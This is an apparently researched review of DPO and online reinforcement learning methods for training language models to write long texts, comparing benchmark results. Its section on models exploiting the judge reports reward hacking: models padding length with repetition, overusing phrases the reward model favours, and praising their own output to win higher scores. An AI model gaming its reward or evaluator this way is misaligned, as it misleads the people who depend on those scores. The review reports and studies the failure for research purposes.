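Preference training can also make a model repeat itself, but the clearest example comes from a variant of DPO. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the preference in pairs whose rejected answer was factually correct, which made up about two-thirds of the data on the stories. Training then lowered the probability of the answers originally marked as chosen, including the special token that ends a text. In early runs, the model could no longer stop and repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit.

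Leaving the end token out of the sums mostly fixed this, though 2.8% of outputs still repeated themselves up to the limit at the best checkpoint, and 14% did by the end of training. The result is a warning about including the end token in the sums and about training for too long. It is hardly evidence that DPO in general causes repetition, because ordinary DPO never collapsed in this way.

The same mechanism may have helped in long-form writing. If rejected texts often stop too early, DPO makes the end token less likely at those points. That would fit the large gains in completion rates on LongGenBench.

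DPO can also reduce repetition when the preference pairs target it. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes training with examples that contained 2, 4, 8 or 16 repetitions. Repetition rates for three kinds of failure fell from 13–60% to 0–2%. Each test had only 25 to 30 cases, but the reductions are too large to be due to chance. Repetition is easy to label and looks much the same wherever it occurs, unlike most faults in an article.

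### How well the explanation fits long-form writing

Runaway length does not explain the flat quality scores, because it would have lowered length scores. Whole-response DPO raised the average length scores of the LongWriter models that Ping and colleagues and Bai and colleagues trained.

The Qwen model may have become somewhat wordier after DPO. Its length score fell from 90.8 to 86.3 on requests for fewer than 500 words and rose by two to five points in the three longer ranges, as expected if it tended to write more in general. But the Llama model improved on short requests too. Above 4,000 words, Qwen's score was still only 60.9 after DPO. If its texts were too short, that score corresponds to about 56% of the requested length, so the model needed to write more.

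Saturation is harder to rule out because length scores don't measure it. It would explain why a model makes broad changes, such as finishing more of a task, but stops learning before it makes finer improvements. But the gain on Chinese prompts came from the same loss, so saturation cannot always prevent quality from improving. Saturation may also have had little effect on the baseline that Ping and colleagues trained, since few of its prompts explicitly asked for long texts.

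Their step-level method does not settle the question either, because a step has at most 2,048 tokens, and shorter texts in the pairs could reduce saturation as well as make the feedback more precise. A direct test would train three models on the same complete articles, one with ordinary DPO, one with a smaller $\beta$ and one with a reward averaged over tokens, then compare their margins and their writing. No published study appears to have tested any length-corrected form of DPO on long-form writing, although one may exist.

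The closest evidence comes from a different method, which avoids unequal lengths by using the same text on both sides of each comparison. In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) trained a Mistral-7B model on human-written texts, pairing each text with its correct instruction and, as the negative example, a corrupted version of that instruction. The model wrote about 5,000 tokens at a time, and human evaluators generally preferred its texts to those of a version with only supervised fine-tuning. However, it scored 53.5 for quality on LongBench-Write, the lowest of the 11 models that *LongWriter-Zero* lists. The list does not include the version with only supervised fine-tuning, so we cannot tell from the score whether the preference training helped.

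## The view that offline training is the limit, not the single verdict

The whole-response DPO experiments on long-form writing all used texts collected beforehand, so no judge assessed the model's writing as it changed during training. Some researchers see this as the main weakness of DPO. If they are right, one verdict per text could be enough, provided the model writes those texts during training.

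### How uncorrected errors could build up

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument. As training progresses, the model's own writing looks less like the training pairs, so the loss corrects texts that the model no longer produces. The proposed remedy is online DPO, in which the model writes several new answers at every step, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the next pair.

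Long texts may suffer more from this problem, because a model writes each paragraph as a continuation of its own earlier ones. Suppose that in every 100-word paragraph the model has a 2% chance of drifting into text that its training pairs don't cover, such as a plot that contradicts itself, and that it never recovers. It would then drift in about 18% of 1,000-word texts and 64% of 5,000-word texts.

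| Length of text | Chance of no drift at all | Average share of the text affected |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 94% | 4% |
| 4,000 words | 45% | 32% |
| 10,000 words | 13% | 57% |

Permanent drift is a worst case. Pre-training covers a vast range of text, so a model can often write a good section after a poor one.

The mismatch may also have been fairly small in the long-form experiments. Ping and colleagues and Bai and colleagues sampled their long pairs from the model they were about to train, whereas the guide assumes that a different model wrote them, often an older version of the one in training. Their pairs therefore became outdated only as the model changed. The Llama model did change, since it completed far more of the LongGenBench tasks after DPO. If it also wrote more on its training prompts, no judge compared the extra material.

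Offline training has another weakness, which affects texts of any length. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected text without controlling where that probability goes. When Razin and colleagues trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never", much of the probability went to "Yes". In online training, the model would soon have answered "Yes", and a judge could have given that answer a low score.

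### Online training with one verdict per text

The best evidence for this view is that online reinforcement learning can improve long-form writing even when each text gets a single overall reward. *LongWriter-Zero* trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that had not been fine-tuned on example answers, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. The prompts came from public chat logs, filtered to keep only requests that called for long, high-quality writing.

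For each prompt, the current model writes a group of answers of up to 14,000 tokens, and each answer gets three rewards. The first is for length. Another model predicts a suitable range, from $L_{\text{low}}$ to $L_{\text{up}}$ words, and an answer of $l$ words earns

$$r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } L_{\text{low}}\le l\le L_{\text{up}},\\[1ex] l/L_{\text{low}} & \text{if } l<L_{\text{low}},\\[1ex] (L_{\max}-l)/(L_{\max}-L_{\text{up}}) & \text{if } l>L_{\text{up}},\end{cases}$$

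where $L_{\max}$ is an upper limit. For a 3,000-word essay the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words, so an essay of 1,350 words earns 0.5.

The second reward comes from a 72-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences between pieces of writing. It scores overall quality, including fluency and coherence. The third reward, for format, requires one planning section followed by one answer. It also penalises repetition, since a model could otherwise reach the required length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

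GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The method averages the three advantages with equal weight, because adding the raw rewards would let the reward with the largest scale dominate. If an answer has advantages of 1.2 for writing, −0.3 for length and 0 for format, its final advantage is 0.3. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative ones less probable, and the model then writes a new group.

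GRPO applies the final advantage to the complete output, so a strong opening and a repetitive ending get the same credit. Whole-response DPO has the same credit-assignment problem, while other methods reward separate segments of a text. However, GRPO's verdict contains more information than DPO's because it is a graded number that combines three rewards.

### What LongWriter-Zero gained from planning and pre-training

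The model first writes a planning section, where it considers structure, style and audience, and only the text after that section counts as the answer. The final version also had extra pre-training on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers before its 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The team tested these additions on WritingBench, which gives scores from 1 to 10, and on its own benchmark, Arena-Write. Arena-Write compares the model's answers to 100 prompts with those of six other models and gives an Elo rating, as in chess.

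| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on LongWriter's examples and other writing data | 8.08 | 964 |
| Online training, no planning | 8.04 | 668 |
| Online training with planning | 8.12 | 1,221 |
| Online training with planning and extra pre-training | 8.69 | 1,447 |

Without planning, online training raised the Arena-Write rating from about 200 to 668, so the model did learn from a single reward per text. But ordinary fine-tuning reached 964. Online training beat fine-tuning only when the model also planned. Extra pre-training helped the online method much more than it helped fine-tuning, whose rating rose only from 964 to 971.

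A smaller 14B version scored 8.49 on WritingBench, compared with 7.60 for the standard chat model of that size. Human annotators also tended to prefer the 32B model's answers to those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, two much larger models. None of these tests included a version trained with offline DPO.

The only comparison with DPO is on LongBench-Write, where LongWriter-Zero scores 86.3 overall (the average of length and quality) and LongWriter-9B-DPO scores 84.0. This 2.3-point gap is weak evidence about online training, because LongWriter-Zero also had 32 billion parameters instead of 9 billion, a different base model, the extra pre-training and the planning step.

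Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) rescored both models in *Writing-RL* and found a wider gap in quality, 85.90 against 80.83. But the standard Qwen2.5-7B chat model scored 87.20 on the same test, and a 7B model fine-tuned on WritingBench's training data scored 92.56. Fine-tuning on good examples evidently affected this score more than model size or online training did.

### How much depends on the reward

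Lei and colleagues' own method gives better evidence, because they compared models before and after online training. They began with models already fine-tuned for writing and used a pairwise reward. A judge model compares each new text with a reference text for the same prompt, and the new text earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Judges tend to favour the first text, so the new text always comes second to put it at a disadvantage.

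The references get harder during training. For each prompt, the team collected answers from the starting model and four stronger ones, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and ranked them by quality. The weakest answer is the first reference. Each time the model beats the current reference, the next answer up the ranking becomes the reference for that prompt.

| Before → after online training | WritingBench | Creative writing | LongBench-Write quality |
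|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.71 → 87.23 | 70.24 → 73.19 | 92.56 → 93.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.75 → 87.11 | 77.70 → 82.67 | 90.67 → 92.09 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.95 → 88.27 | 79.27 → 83.17 | 93.75 → 94.17 |

All three models improved by three to five points on the first two benchmarks. Further fine-tuning of the 7B and 8B models on the best references hardly changed their average scores, so imitating good texts helped much less than training to beat them. Human readers also preferred the online-trained models in a comparison on 100 prompts.

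On LongBench-Write, though, online training gained only 0.4 to 1.4 points. Whole-response DPO changed the LongWriter models' average quality by 0.0 and 0.6 points on the same benchmark. Scores above 90 leave less room for improvement, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a researcher who used only this benchmark might have concluded that online training did little too.

Lei and colleagues also tested a pointwise reward, for which a judge grades each text separately. It raised the 7B model's WritingBench score from 83.71 to 84.50, while the pairwise reward raised it to 86.98. Both versions trained online with one verdict per text, so about three-quarters of the pairwise gain depended on how the judge reached its verdict. When the pairwise judge always compared the model's text with the best available reference, the model rarely won and so had few successes to learn from,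 and its score fell to 82.51, below where it started.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, found even larger differences between rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the web and write research reports, with eight reports per prompt. In the simplest version of their method, a judge compares the reports in pairs using criteria written for that prompt, and the winners advance until one remains, which takes seven comparisons. A report gets one point for each win, and the researchers repeat the tournament with a new random draw. Each report's total, rescaled to between 0 and 1 within the group, becomes its reward for quality. In another version, the judge picks the best two reports out of four.

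The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, after two passes through the training data.

| How the judge's assessment becomes a reward | Overall score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.13 |
| One overall grade per report | 32.14 |
| Weighted average of grades on separate criteria | 41.20 |
| Grades on separate criteria, each normalised within the group (GDPO) | 50.71 |
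| Share of wins against all other reports in the group | 50.57 |
| Best tournament setting | 55.09 |

Yang and colleagues report that tournaments gained 4.52 points over the strongest baseline, which they take to be the one that scored 50.57. GDPO scored slightly higher in their results, which makes the gain 4.38. The tournament score of 55.09 is also the best of ten settings, each apparently trained once, with scores as low as 46.04. The ten settings average 51.8, only about a point above GDPO. The evidence that tournaments beat other good rewards is therefore weaker than the reported gain suggests, although tournaments also did best when a different judge scored models from an earlier stage of training.

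The difference between good and poor rewards is much larger. Every trained model in the table learned online, with the same base model, prompts and judge, and each report got one total reward. Some models gained more than 18 points, while the one trained on a single overall grade did not improve. Online training with one verdict per text can therefore work very well, but not when the verdict is poor.

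Yang and colleagues suggest that grading each report separately often produces scores that are too similar within a group. If all eight reports get 7.5 out of 10, every quality advantage is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Comparing the four samples directly might therefore have improved the offline DPO pairs too, without any online training.

### When the model exploits the judge

Online training can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce texts that the judge overrates. A fixed set of pairs contains the judge's mistakes too, but only about texts already in the set. During online training, the model can generate new texts that the judge overrates and then learn to produce more like them.

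*LongWriter-Zero* describes three behaviours of this kind. The model sometimes opened its texts with stock phrases such as "Early morning...", repeated passages with small changes to reach the required length, and added sophisticated-sounding words that the reward model scored highly. The repetition continued despite penalties for overlapping sentences and phrases. Stronger checks reduced these behaviours but did not eliminate them.

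Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, saw a more serious failure. They trained Qwen3-32B's base model with a reward model that scores each text separately, and some of its answers became gibberish. The trained model still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than any other model they tested, but only 2.83 on their own test, whose scores agreed closely with human judgements.

They then trained the same base model with a pairwise reward that compared each text with a randomly chosen one from the same group. This model scored lower on WritingBench, at 8.29, but higher on the team's own test, at 3.84. The first model had also learned to praise its own work. On average, 22% of its output explained how well it had met the request, compared with about 4% for the model trained on comparisons.

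The reward model that led to gibberish had been the more accurate of the two on existing pairs of creative texts, agreeing with the labels 65% of the time against 58%. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge withstands a model that is learning to please it. (The team changed the training algorithm along with the reward, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.)

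This casts some doubt on the WritingBench gains of LongWriter-Zero and Writing-RL. Both papers also report favourable human evaluations, which makes it unlikely that their models merely learned to exploit a benchmark.

Smaller failures are common. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a model to write stories with rewards based on lists of criteria raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.5 to 13.6. A version with pairwise rewards and gradually harder training lowered it to 7.5. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models whose rewards came partly from fixed rules.

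*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, attributes repetition to rewards for surface features, such as length, combined with a weak penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It recommends a coefficient of at least 0.005 for the penalty. Writing-RL used 0.001, and LongWriter-Zero removed the penalty. DPO's loss includes a penalty for drift, which may be an advantage when the judge is unreliable.

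### Offline and online training on the same model

A fair test would train one model on the same prompts with the same judge, once offline and once online. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on chat answers of ordinary length in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, the source that Ping and colleagues used for their long-form experiment. A reward model scored complete answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair for DPO. The DPO versions differed in how often the latest version of the model wrote new answers.

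| | AlpacaEval (GPT-4 as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, model renewed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, model renewed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, model renewed at every update | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO scored 30 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval, which measures length-corrected win rates, and 12 points higher on Arena-Hard. Both methods used the same loss function and one preference per pair of complete answers. This is the strongest evidence for the view that offline training is the limit, because it shows that training on new texts can improve results a lot without finer feedback.

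Part of the gain may come from training on more texts. Training ran for up to 1,500 steps, and one pass through the prompts took 32. If the offline version had one pair per prompt, it could have used the same 1,000 pairs nearly 47 times, while the online version kept getting new ones. An offline run with tens of thousands of different pairs would separate the effect of more data from that of up-to-date data.

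Online training also had side effects. Answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 47.4% to 35.0% after online DPO on the chat prompts. Offline DPO nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score, so a fixed set of pairs can teach a model a lot about short answers.

Online training does not always outperform offline training. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compared offline DPO with online GRPO on image generation, using the same training data and reward models and similar compute. DPO did better by an average of 11.53% on the kind of task used in training, though GRPO sometimes generalised better to other tasks.

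No published study appears to have made this comparison for writing thousands of words long. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) comes fairly close, using offline DPO as a baseline for GRPO on long factual answers. But it rewards factual accuracy as well as general quality, and accuracy is easier to check than the quality of a story or an essay.

The resources required are one likely reason for the gap. LongWriter-Zero needed 64 high-end GPUs, and one run of Tournament-GRPO took between about 1,700 and 3,600 GPU-hours. But Writing-RL needed only 192 GPU-hours and $54 in judging fees per run, plus a one-off $609 and 76 GPU-hours to prepare the data. It sampled roughly 12,800 texts (about 400 steps with 32 texts each), not many more than the 10,000 needed for four samples from each of 2,500 prompts. The results for chat answers suggest that a long-form test could need even fewer resources,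 since renewing the model every ten updates worked almost as well on AlpacaEval as renewing it after every update.

Offline training cannot fully explain the flat English scores, because it produced the gain on Chinese prompts. Step-level DPO, which is also offline, raised the average scores of both LongWriter models.

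## LongDPO, which compares alternative continuations

The gains from step-level DPO come from LongDPO, a method by Ping and colleagues that builds each training text in segments. At each stage, the model writes four continuations of the same text, a larger model rates them, and two of the four become a preference pair. LongDPO also filters out contradictions and rewrites weak passages, so the length of the compared texts is not its only difference from whole-response DPO.

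### Building a text as a tree

Given a user's instruction, a LongWriter model writes four opening segments of up to 2,048 tokens each. The search selects one, and the model writes four continuations of it. The search tree has at most four layers, so a finished text has at most 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 English words.

The judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rates each new segment as a continuation of the instruction and the text so far, using seven principles, including factual accuracy and insight. For each principle, it spreads a total weight of 1 over the grades from 1 to 5, and the rating is the weighted average of those grades. For example, a weight of 0.6 on grade 3 and 0.4 on grade 4 gives a rating of 3.4. This makes ties less likely than with whole grades. The segment's reward is the average of its seven ratings.

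To decide which segment to continue, LongDPO uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring the most promising branches in a large tree of choices. Each segment $i$ gets a score:

$$\text{UCB}_i=v_i+\alpha\sqrt{2\ln\frac{N_i}{1+n_i}}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the segment's value, based on the judge's rewards, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $N_i$ is the number of visits to its parent, the segment before it. The second term is a bonus for rarely visited segments, scaled by the constant $\alpha$. If the search has visited the parent four times, an unvisited continuation gets a bonus of $1.67\alpha$, while one with three visits gets none. When the search reaches the end of a branch, it updates the values and visit counts of the earlier segments.

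When the search first reaches a layer, the four new continuations share a parent and have no visits, so the bonus makes no difference and their order depends only on their rewards. In their preprint, Ping and colleagues ranked the continuations by reward alone. LongDPO takes only one pair from each layer, so the search may follow a single path down the tree, although the published description doesn't give the number of passes.

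### The memory of facts

Before the search accepts a continuation, it checks the text for contradictions with earlier segments. Each time the search selects a segment, the judge lists the segment's factual statements, replacing pronouns with names so that each statement makes sense by itself. The judge drops any statement that conflicts with its own knowledge, and the rest go into a memory.

In the next layer, the search goes through the continuations from highest to lowest score and splits each one into 128-word chunks. A small embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, compares every chunk with every stored fact. If the similarity is at least 0.8, the judge decides whether the fact and the chunk contradict each other. If they do, the search moves to the next continuation. The check does not apply to the first layer because the memory is still empty.

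This procedure can miss contradictions in several ways. The memory holds only facts from earlier segments, so two conflicting statements within one 1,500-word segment affect only the judge's rating. A contradiction phrased in very different words may fall below the similarity threshold. In fiction, the judge may leave an event out of the memory because it considers the event false. If that happens in a story where Napoleon wins at Waterloo, a later segment in which he lost the battle would pass the check.

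### Choosing, rewriting and training

In each layer, LongDPO takes the continuation with the highest reward among those with no detected contradiction as the chosen text. It picks one of the other three at random as the rejected text, which may have a higher reward than the chosen text if a contradiction was detected in it.

Ping and colleagues found that many chosen segments had low rewards. Sampling more continuations would take a lot of compute and might not help much, so they had the LongWriter model rewrite every chosen segment with a reward of 2.5 or less. For each principle, they looked for a continuation in the same layer that was rated higher than the chosen one. The judge model then generated an explanation of why that continuation was better, a confidence score from 1 to 5, and a writing suggestion of one or two sentences based on the explanation. The LongWriter model received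 up to three suggestions, starting with those with the highest confidence scores, and wrote a new segment to replace the chosen one. The published procedure does not include rating the new segment or checking its consistency.

Training then applies the step-level loss to these pairs and ordinary DPO to the short UltraFeedback answers mixed in with them.

### One layer of an invented request

Suppose a user asks for a 5,000-word story about a family that runs a ferry. The search has selected an opening segment, and the memory records that Jonas, the captain, cannot swim. The model writes four continuations: a storm at sea, a quarrel about selling the ferry, a flashback to Jonas's childhood and a description of the harbour. The judge rates them as follows.

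| Principle | Storm | Quarrel | Flashback | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Usefulness | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Format and logic | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Full information, little repetition | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Reading experience | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Insight | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward (average) | 3.14 | 2.43 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

The search tries the storm first. In one chunk, Jonas dives overboard and swims to a drowning passenger. The chunk is similar enough to the stored fact for the judge to compare them, and the judge finds a contradiction. The search then moves on to the quarrel, which passes the check and becomes the chosen text.

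The quarrel's reward is below 2.5, so it needs rewriting. At least one other continuation has a higher rating on five of the principles, all except safety and reading experience. The judge writes a critique for each of the five, and one suggestion might be to give every family member a clear reason for wanting to keep or sell the ferry. The LongWriter model then rewrites the quarrel using the three suggestions with the highest confidence.

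The rejected text is equally likely to be the storm, the flashback or the harbour. If it is the storm, DPO lowers the probability of the contradiction, but also of everything in the scene that the judge rated above the original quarrel. If it is the flashback, whether the model learns anything useful from the pair depends mostly on the rewrite, because the original gap in reward was only 0.14.

### Many pairs may contain complete answers

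LongDPO compares continuations of a partial text only when the text is longer than one segment. If a complete answer fits into 2,048 tokens, the four candidates in the first layer are complete answers, and the loss is the same as in whole-response DPO. This was probably common, because the 2,500 instructions came from WildChat, where few requests explicitly ask for long texts. When answers are this short, LongDPO differs from the baseline mainly in that it rewrites weak chosen answers.

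Longer answers can yield more training pairs. An instruction can produce up to four pairs, one per layer, while the whole-response recipe produces one. The two training sets may therefore have differed in size as well as format.

### Scores on LongBench-Write

After LongDPO, the three models had the following scores on the English prompts.

| Model and measure | Under 500 words | 500 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | Over 4,000 | Average |
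|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Llama (8B), quality | 86.27 | 91.25 | 90.53 | 85.06 | 88.28 |
| LongWriter-Llama (8B), length | 90.68 | 77.23 | 93.35 | 88.25 | 87.38 |
| LongWriter-Qwen (7B), quality | 91.91 | 91.25 | 85.60 | 85.41 | 88.54 |
| LongWriter-Qwen (7B), length | 88.93 | 85.47 | 88.63 | 71.14 | 83.54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, quality | 91.25 | 90.53 | 89.01 | 86.04 | 89.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, length | 91.75 | 85.69 | 78.79 | 21.50 | 69.43 |

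Average quality was 2.6 points higher with LongDPO than with whole-response DPO for the Llama model, 3.5 points higher for the 7B Qwen model and 1.7 points higher for the 14B model. These gains are well above the judge's noise of about half a point.

Ping and colleagues also trained the two LongWriter models with chosen segments rewritten if their reward was below 2.0 or 3.0, instead of 2.5. Across the three thresholds, all six versions had higher average scores, from 86.80 to 89.57, than their counterparts trained on whole responses. This makes it even less likely that the overall gain was luck.

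The evidence is weaker for the longest texts. Of the three versions, the one in the table had the highest quality score above 4,000 words for both models, but the other two Llama versions scored slightly below whole-response DPO. Across the three thresholds, the Llama model averaged 81.94, only one point above whole-response DPO, and the Qwen model averaged 83.17, 4.4 points above.

GPT-4o scored the 12 longest texts on separate dimensions. Compared with whole-response DPO, LongDPO raised the Llama model's scores most on coherence (77.08 to 85.42) and reading experience (70.83 to 77.08). LongDPO checks each segment against the earlier ones, so one would expect coherence to improve. But the Qwen model's coherence score stayed at 83.33 after both whole-response DPO and LongDPO, and the model improved mainly on accuracy (81.25 to 91.67) and reading experience (70.83 to 79.16). The Llama model's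 gain in coherence amounts to only four marks across the 12 texts.

Length scores also rose after training. For requests above 4,000 words, the Llama model's score rose from 80.80 to 88.25, and the 7B Qwen model's from 58.69 to 71.14. If the 7B Qwen model's texts were too short, they went from about 55% to 63% of the requested length. The 14B model still wrote only about 39% of the requested length, so its quality score of 86.04 in that range is for texts far shorter than requested.

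### LongGenBench and general abilities

LongDPO scored slightly higher than whole-response DPO on every measure in LongGenBench, a test by Wu and colleagues that counts the parts a response finishes and the requirements it meets.

| After LongDPO | Completion rate | STIC-1 (demands met in the parts written) | STIC-2 (all demands met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Llama, 16,000 tokens | 69.38 | 27.59 | 18.45 |
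| LongWriter-Llama, 32,000 tokens | 68.35 | 33.69 | 22.15 |
| LongWriter-Qwen, 16,000 tokens | 98.51 | 33.07 | 32.52 |
| LongWriter-Qwen, 32,000 tokens | 84.95 | 29.86 | 24.32 |

LongDPO scores 0.8 to 4.4 points higher than whole-response DPO in all twelve comparisons, but these are not independent results because the three measures overlap. The Llama scores at 32,000 tokens also changed between the preprint by Ping and colleagues and the final version. LongDPO's completion rate was 66.96 in the preprint and 68.35 in the final version, and using the lower figure would cut its advantage over whole-response DPO from 3.1 points to 1.7.

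Ping and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a diary task in which a biologist must visit the farmers' market every five weeks from week 10. The untuned Llama model sent him there in week 10 but to a botanical garden in week 15. After LongDPO, the model sent him to the market both times. The team also examined the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. In week 15, just over 1% of the trained model's heads focused strongly on the words "farmers market", a pattern absent from the untuned model.

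One diary is weak evidence of a general change. In the parts it wrote, the Llama model met 27.59% of the demands at 16,000 tokens, up from 22.60%, but at 32,000 tokens the share barely changed, from 33.60% to 33.69%.

LongDPO did no visible harm to other abilities. The 7B Qwen model's scores on MMLU, school mathematics and both versions of TruthfulQA stayed within one point of their starting values, whereas whole-response DPO had lowered its TruthfulQA scores. The Llama model gained 2.3 and 2.7 points on the two versions of TruthfulQA, 0.4 on MMLU and 3.6 on school mathematics. On one TruthfulQA question about cities with more rain than Seattle, the untuned model picked "It's always raining in Seattle", while the trained one correctly picked Miami and New Orleans.

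### What the memory test measures

Ping and colleagues tested the memory by training one version of the Qwen model on data collected with it and another on data collected without it. They compared the two on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark from *MiniCheck* (2024) that combines sets of human-labelled claims. For each claim, the model decides whether a given document supports it.

*MiniCheck* gives an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker says that some airlines blame factors outside their control, such as weather and labour problems. Another accepts the excuse for weather but not for labour. A summary states that airlines blame both and that experts disagree. The interview does not fully support this, since the second speaker agreed about the weather. A model has to combine several sentences to detect the error.

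| Qwen model | Average balanced accuracy on 11 datasets |
|---|---|
| Before training | 72.92 |
| Trained on data collected without the memory | 72.30 |
| Trained on data collected with the memory | 73.67 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would score about 50. Training with the memory scored 1.4 points higher than training without it, and 0.75 points higher than no training. It also beat training without the memory on nine of the 11 datasets, which suggests a small but fairly consistent effect.

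The test measures whether the model can check a claim against a supplied document, not whether it contradicts itself in a long story, which the memory is meant to prevent. A model could become slightly better at checking and still contradict in its fourth segment what it wrote in the first. A more direct test would count contradictions in long texts from the two versions, but Ping and colleagues report no such count.

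### Human readers

Three annotators, all students with two years of experience in language technology, compared texts from the LongWriter models before and after LongDPO.

| LongDPO against the untuned model | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 65.0% | 8.3% | 26.7% |
| Consistency | 61.7% | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| Informativeness | 61.7% | 6.7% | 31.6% |

The percentages fit a total of 60 comparisons. If so, LongDPO won 39 and lost 16 on diversity, won 37 and lost 13 on consistency, and won 37 and lost 19 on informativeness. Chance alone would rarely produce such gaps. This result does not depend on GPT-4o, and it supports the claim that LongDPO improved the models.

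LongDPO's human evaluation cannot show that comparing continuations works better than comparing complete answers, because the annotators saw no texts from models trained with DPO on complete answers. In the LongWriter experiment, readers also preferred the model trained on complete answers to its untuned version, in 58% of cases. The two experiments used different models and treated ties differently, so the gap between 58% and LongDPO's 62–65% is weak evidence of which method is better.

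Agreement among the annotators was modest, although Ping and colleagues describe it as high. Pairs of annotators agreed in 58.4 to 65.0% of cases, and would have agreed in roughly 45 to 50% if each had given wins, ties and losses at random in the proportions above. For two of the three pairs, the published table also gives two different agreement figures (63.4% and 65.0% for one, 61.7% and 58.4% for the other), without an explanation.

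### Cost, the judge and the missing ending

LongDPO needs extra computation only to build the training data, because the trained model writes in the ordinary way. In a single pass down the tree, the model generates 16 segments per instruction, or at most 32,768 tokens. That equals four complete answers of 8,192 tokens each, which are enough for one whole-response pair. A full tree with four continuations at every point would have 340 segments, about 21 times as many as a single pass.

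The judge has much more work to do, because even a single pass involves rating 16 segments instead of four answers, as well as extracting facts, checking for contradictions and writing critiques. If every segment added 30 facts to the memory, the judge might have to compare 30 facts with the second segment, 60 with the third and 90 with the fourth. This is up to 180 checks for one instruction, and more if a continuation fails. The similarity filter removes some of these checks, and short answers need none.

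The method also depends on a 70B Llama judge about nine times the size of the models it trains. This judge rates the segments, selects which facts to rely on, detects contradictions and suggests improvements, so a weakness in it could affect every stage. GPT-4o gives the final scores, which reduces the risk that the gains merely reflect Llama's biases. But the two judges use similar criteria, including accuracy, breadth and reading experience, and may well share some biases.

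Another weakness of LongDPO is that it rates each continuation without seeing how the text ends. In the ferry story, a segment that resolves the quarrel in a moving scene could earn a high rating and leave the remaining 2,000 words with no conflict. The search passes values from later segments back to earlier ones, but only along the branches it has explored, and most rejected segments may never be continued. *SuperWriter* (2026) addresses this problem with a tree search that scores the quality of finished texts and passes those scores back to each earlier step.

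## Other methods that grade parts of a long text

The method of Ping and colleagues gives feedback on individual steps in writing a long text. Other methods grade plans, pages or sections. These methods differ in how they obtain their labels and in how much information the judge is given about the rest of the text.

### SuperWriter: scoring plans and drafts by their results

*SuperWriter* fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B to plan a text, draft it from the plan and then refine the draft, writing out its reasoning along the way. The training data comes from GPT-4o, which worked through the same stages for 4,000 long-form requests from public chat logs.

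For preference training, the model writes five plans for each request, four drafts from each plan and three refined versions of each draft, which makes 60 finished texts. Another model, QwQ-32B, scores each text three times on six criteria chosen to suit the type of request. The ten best texts get a reward of +2, the next ten +1, the middle twenty 0, the next ten −1 and the last ten −2.

A draft's reward is the average reward of its three refined versions. If these rank 4th, 15th and 33rd, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, so the draft's reward is 1. A plan's reward is the average reward of its four drafts. The best plan forms a pair with each of the two worst plans. Within each of the two best plans, the best draft forms a pair with the worst. The best and worst refined versions of a draft also form a pair. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss.

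A plan's reward is based on 12 finished texts, so luck in the drafting largely averages out and the method can tell good plans from bad ones. A draft's reward is based on only three. Each draft pair also has a single verdict on two complete drafts, so it contains no more information about which paragraphs are good than a pair in whole-response DPO.

| Qwen2.5-7B | WritingBench (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
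| Before training | 7.43 |
| Fine-tuned to write the final text directly | 8.21 |
| Fine-tuned to plan, draft and refine | 8.47 |
| The same, with DPO at all three stages | 8.51 |

DPO added 0.04 points, compared with 0.26 for writing in stages. The team takes this as evidence that its form of DPO works, but a gain that small could easily be noise. The comparison also does not include a version trained with ordinary DPO on the finished texts, so it cannot show whether passing the scores back to plans and drafts helped.

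### IterDPO: human corrections, page by page

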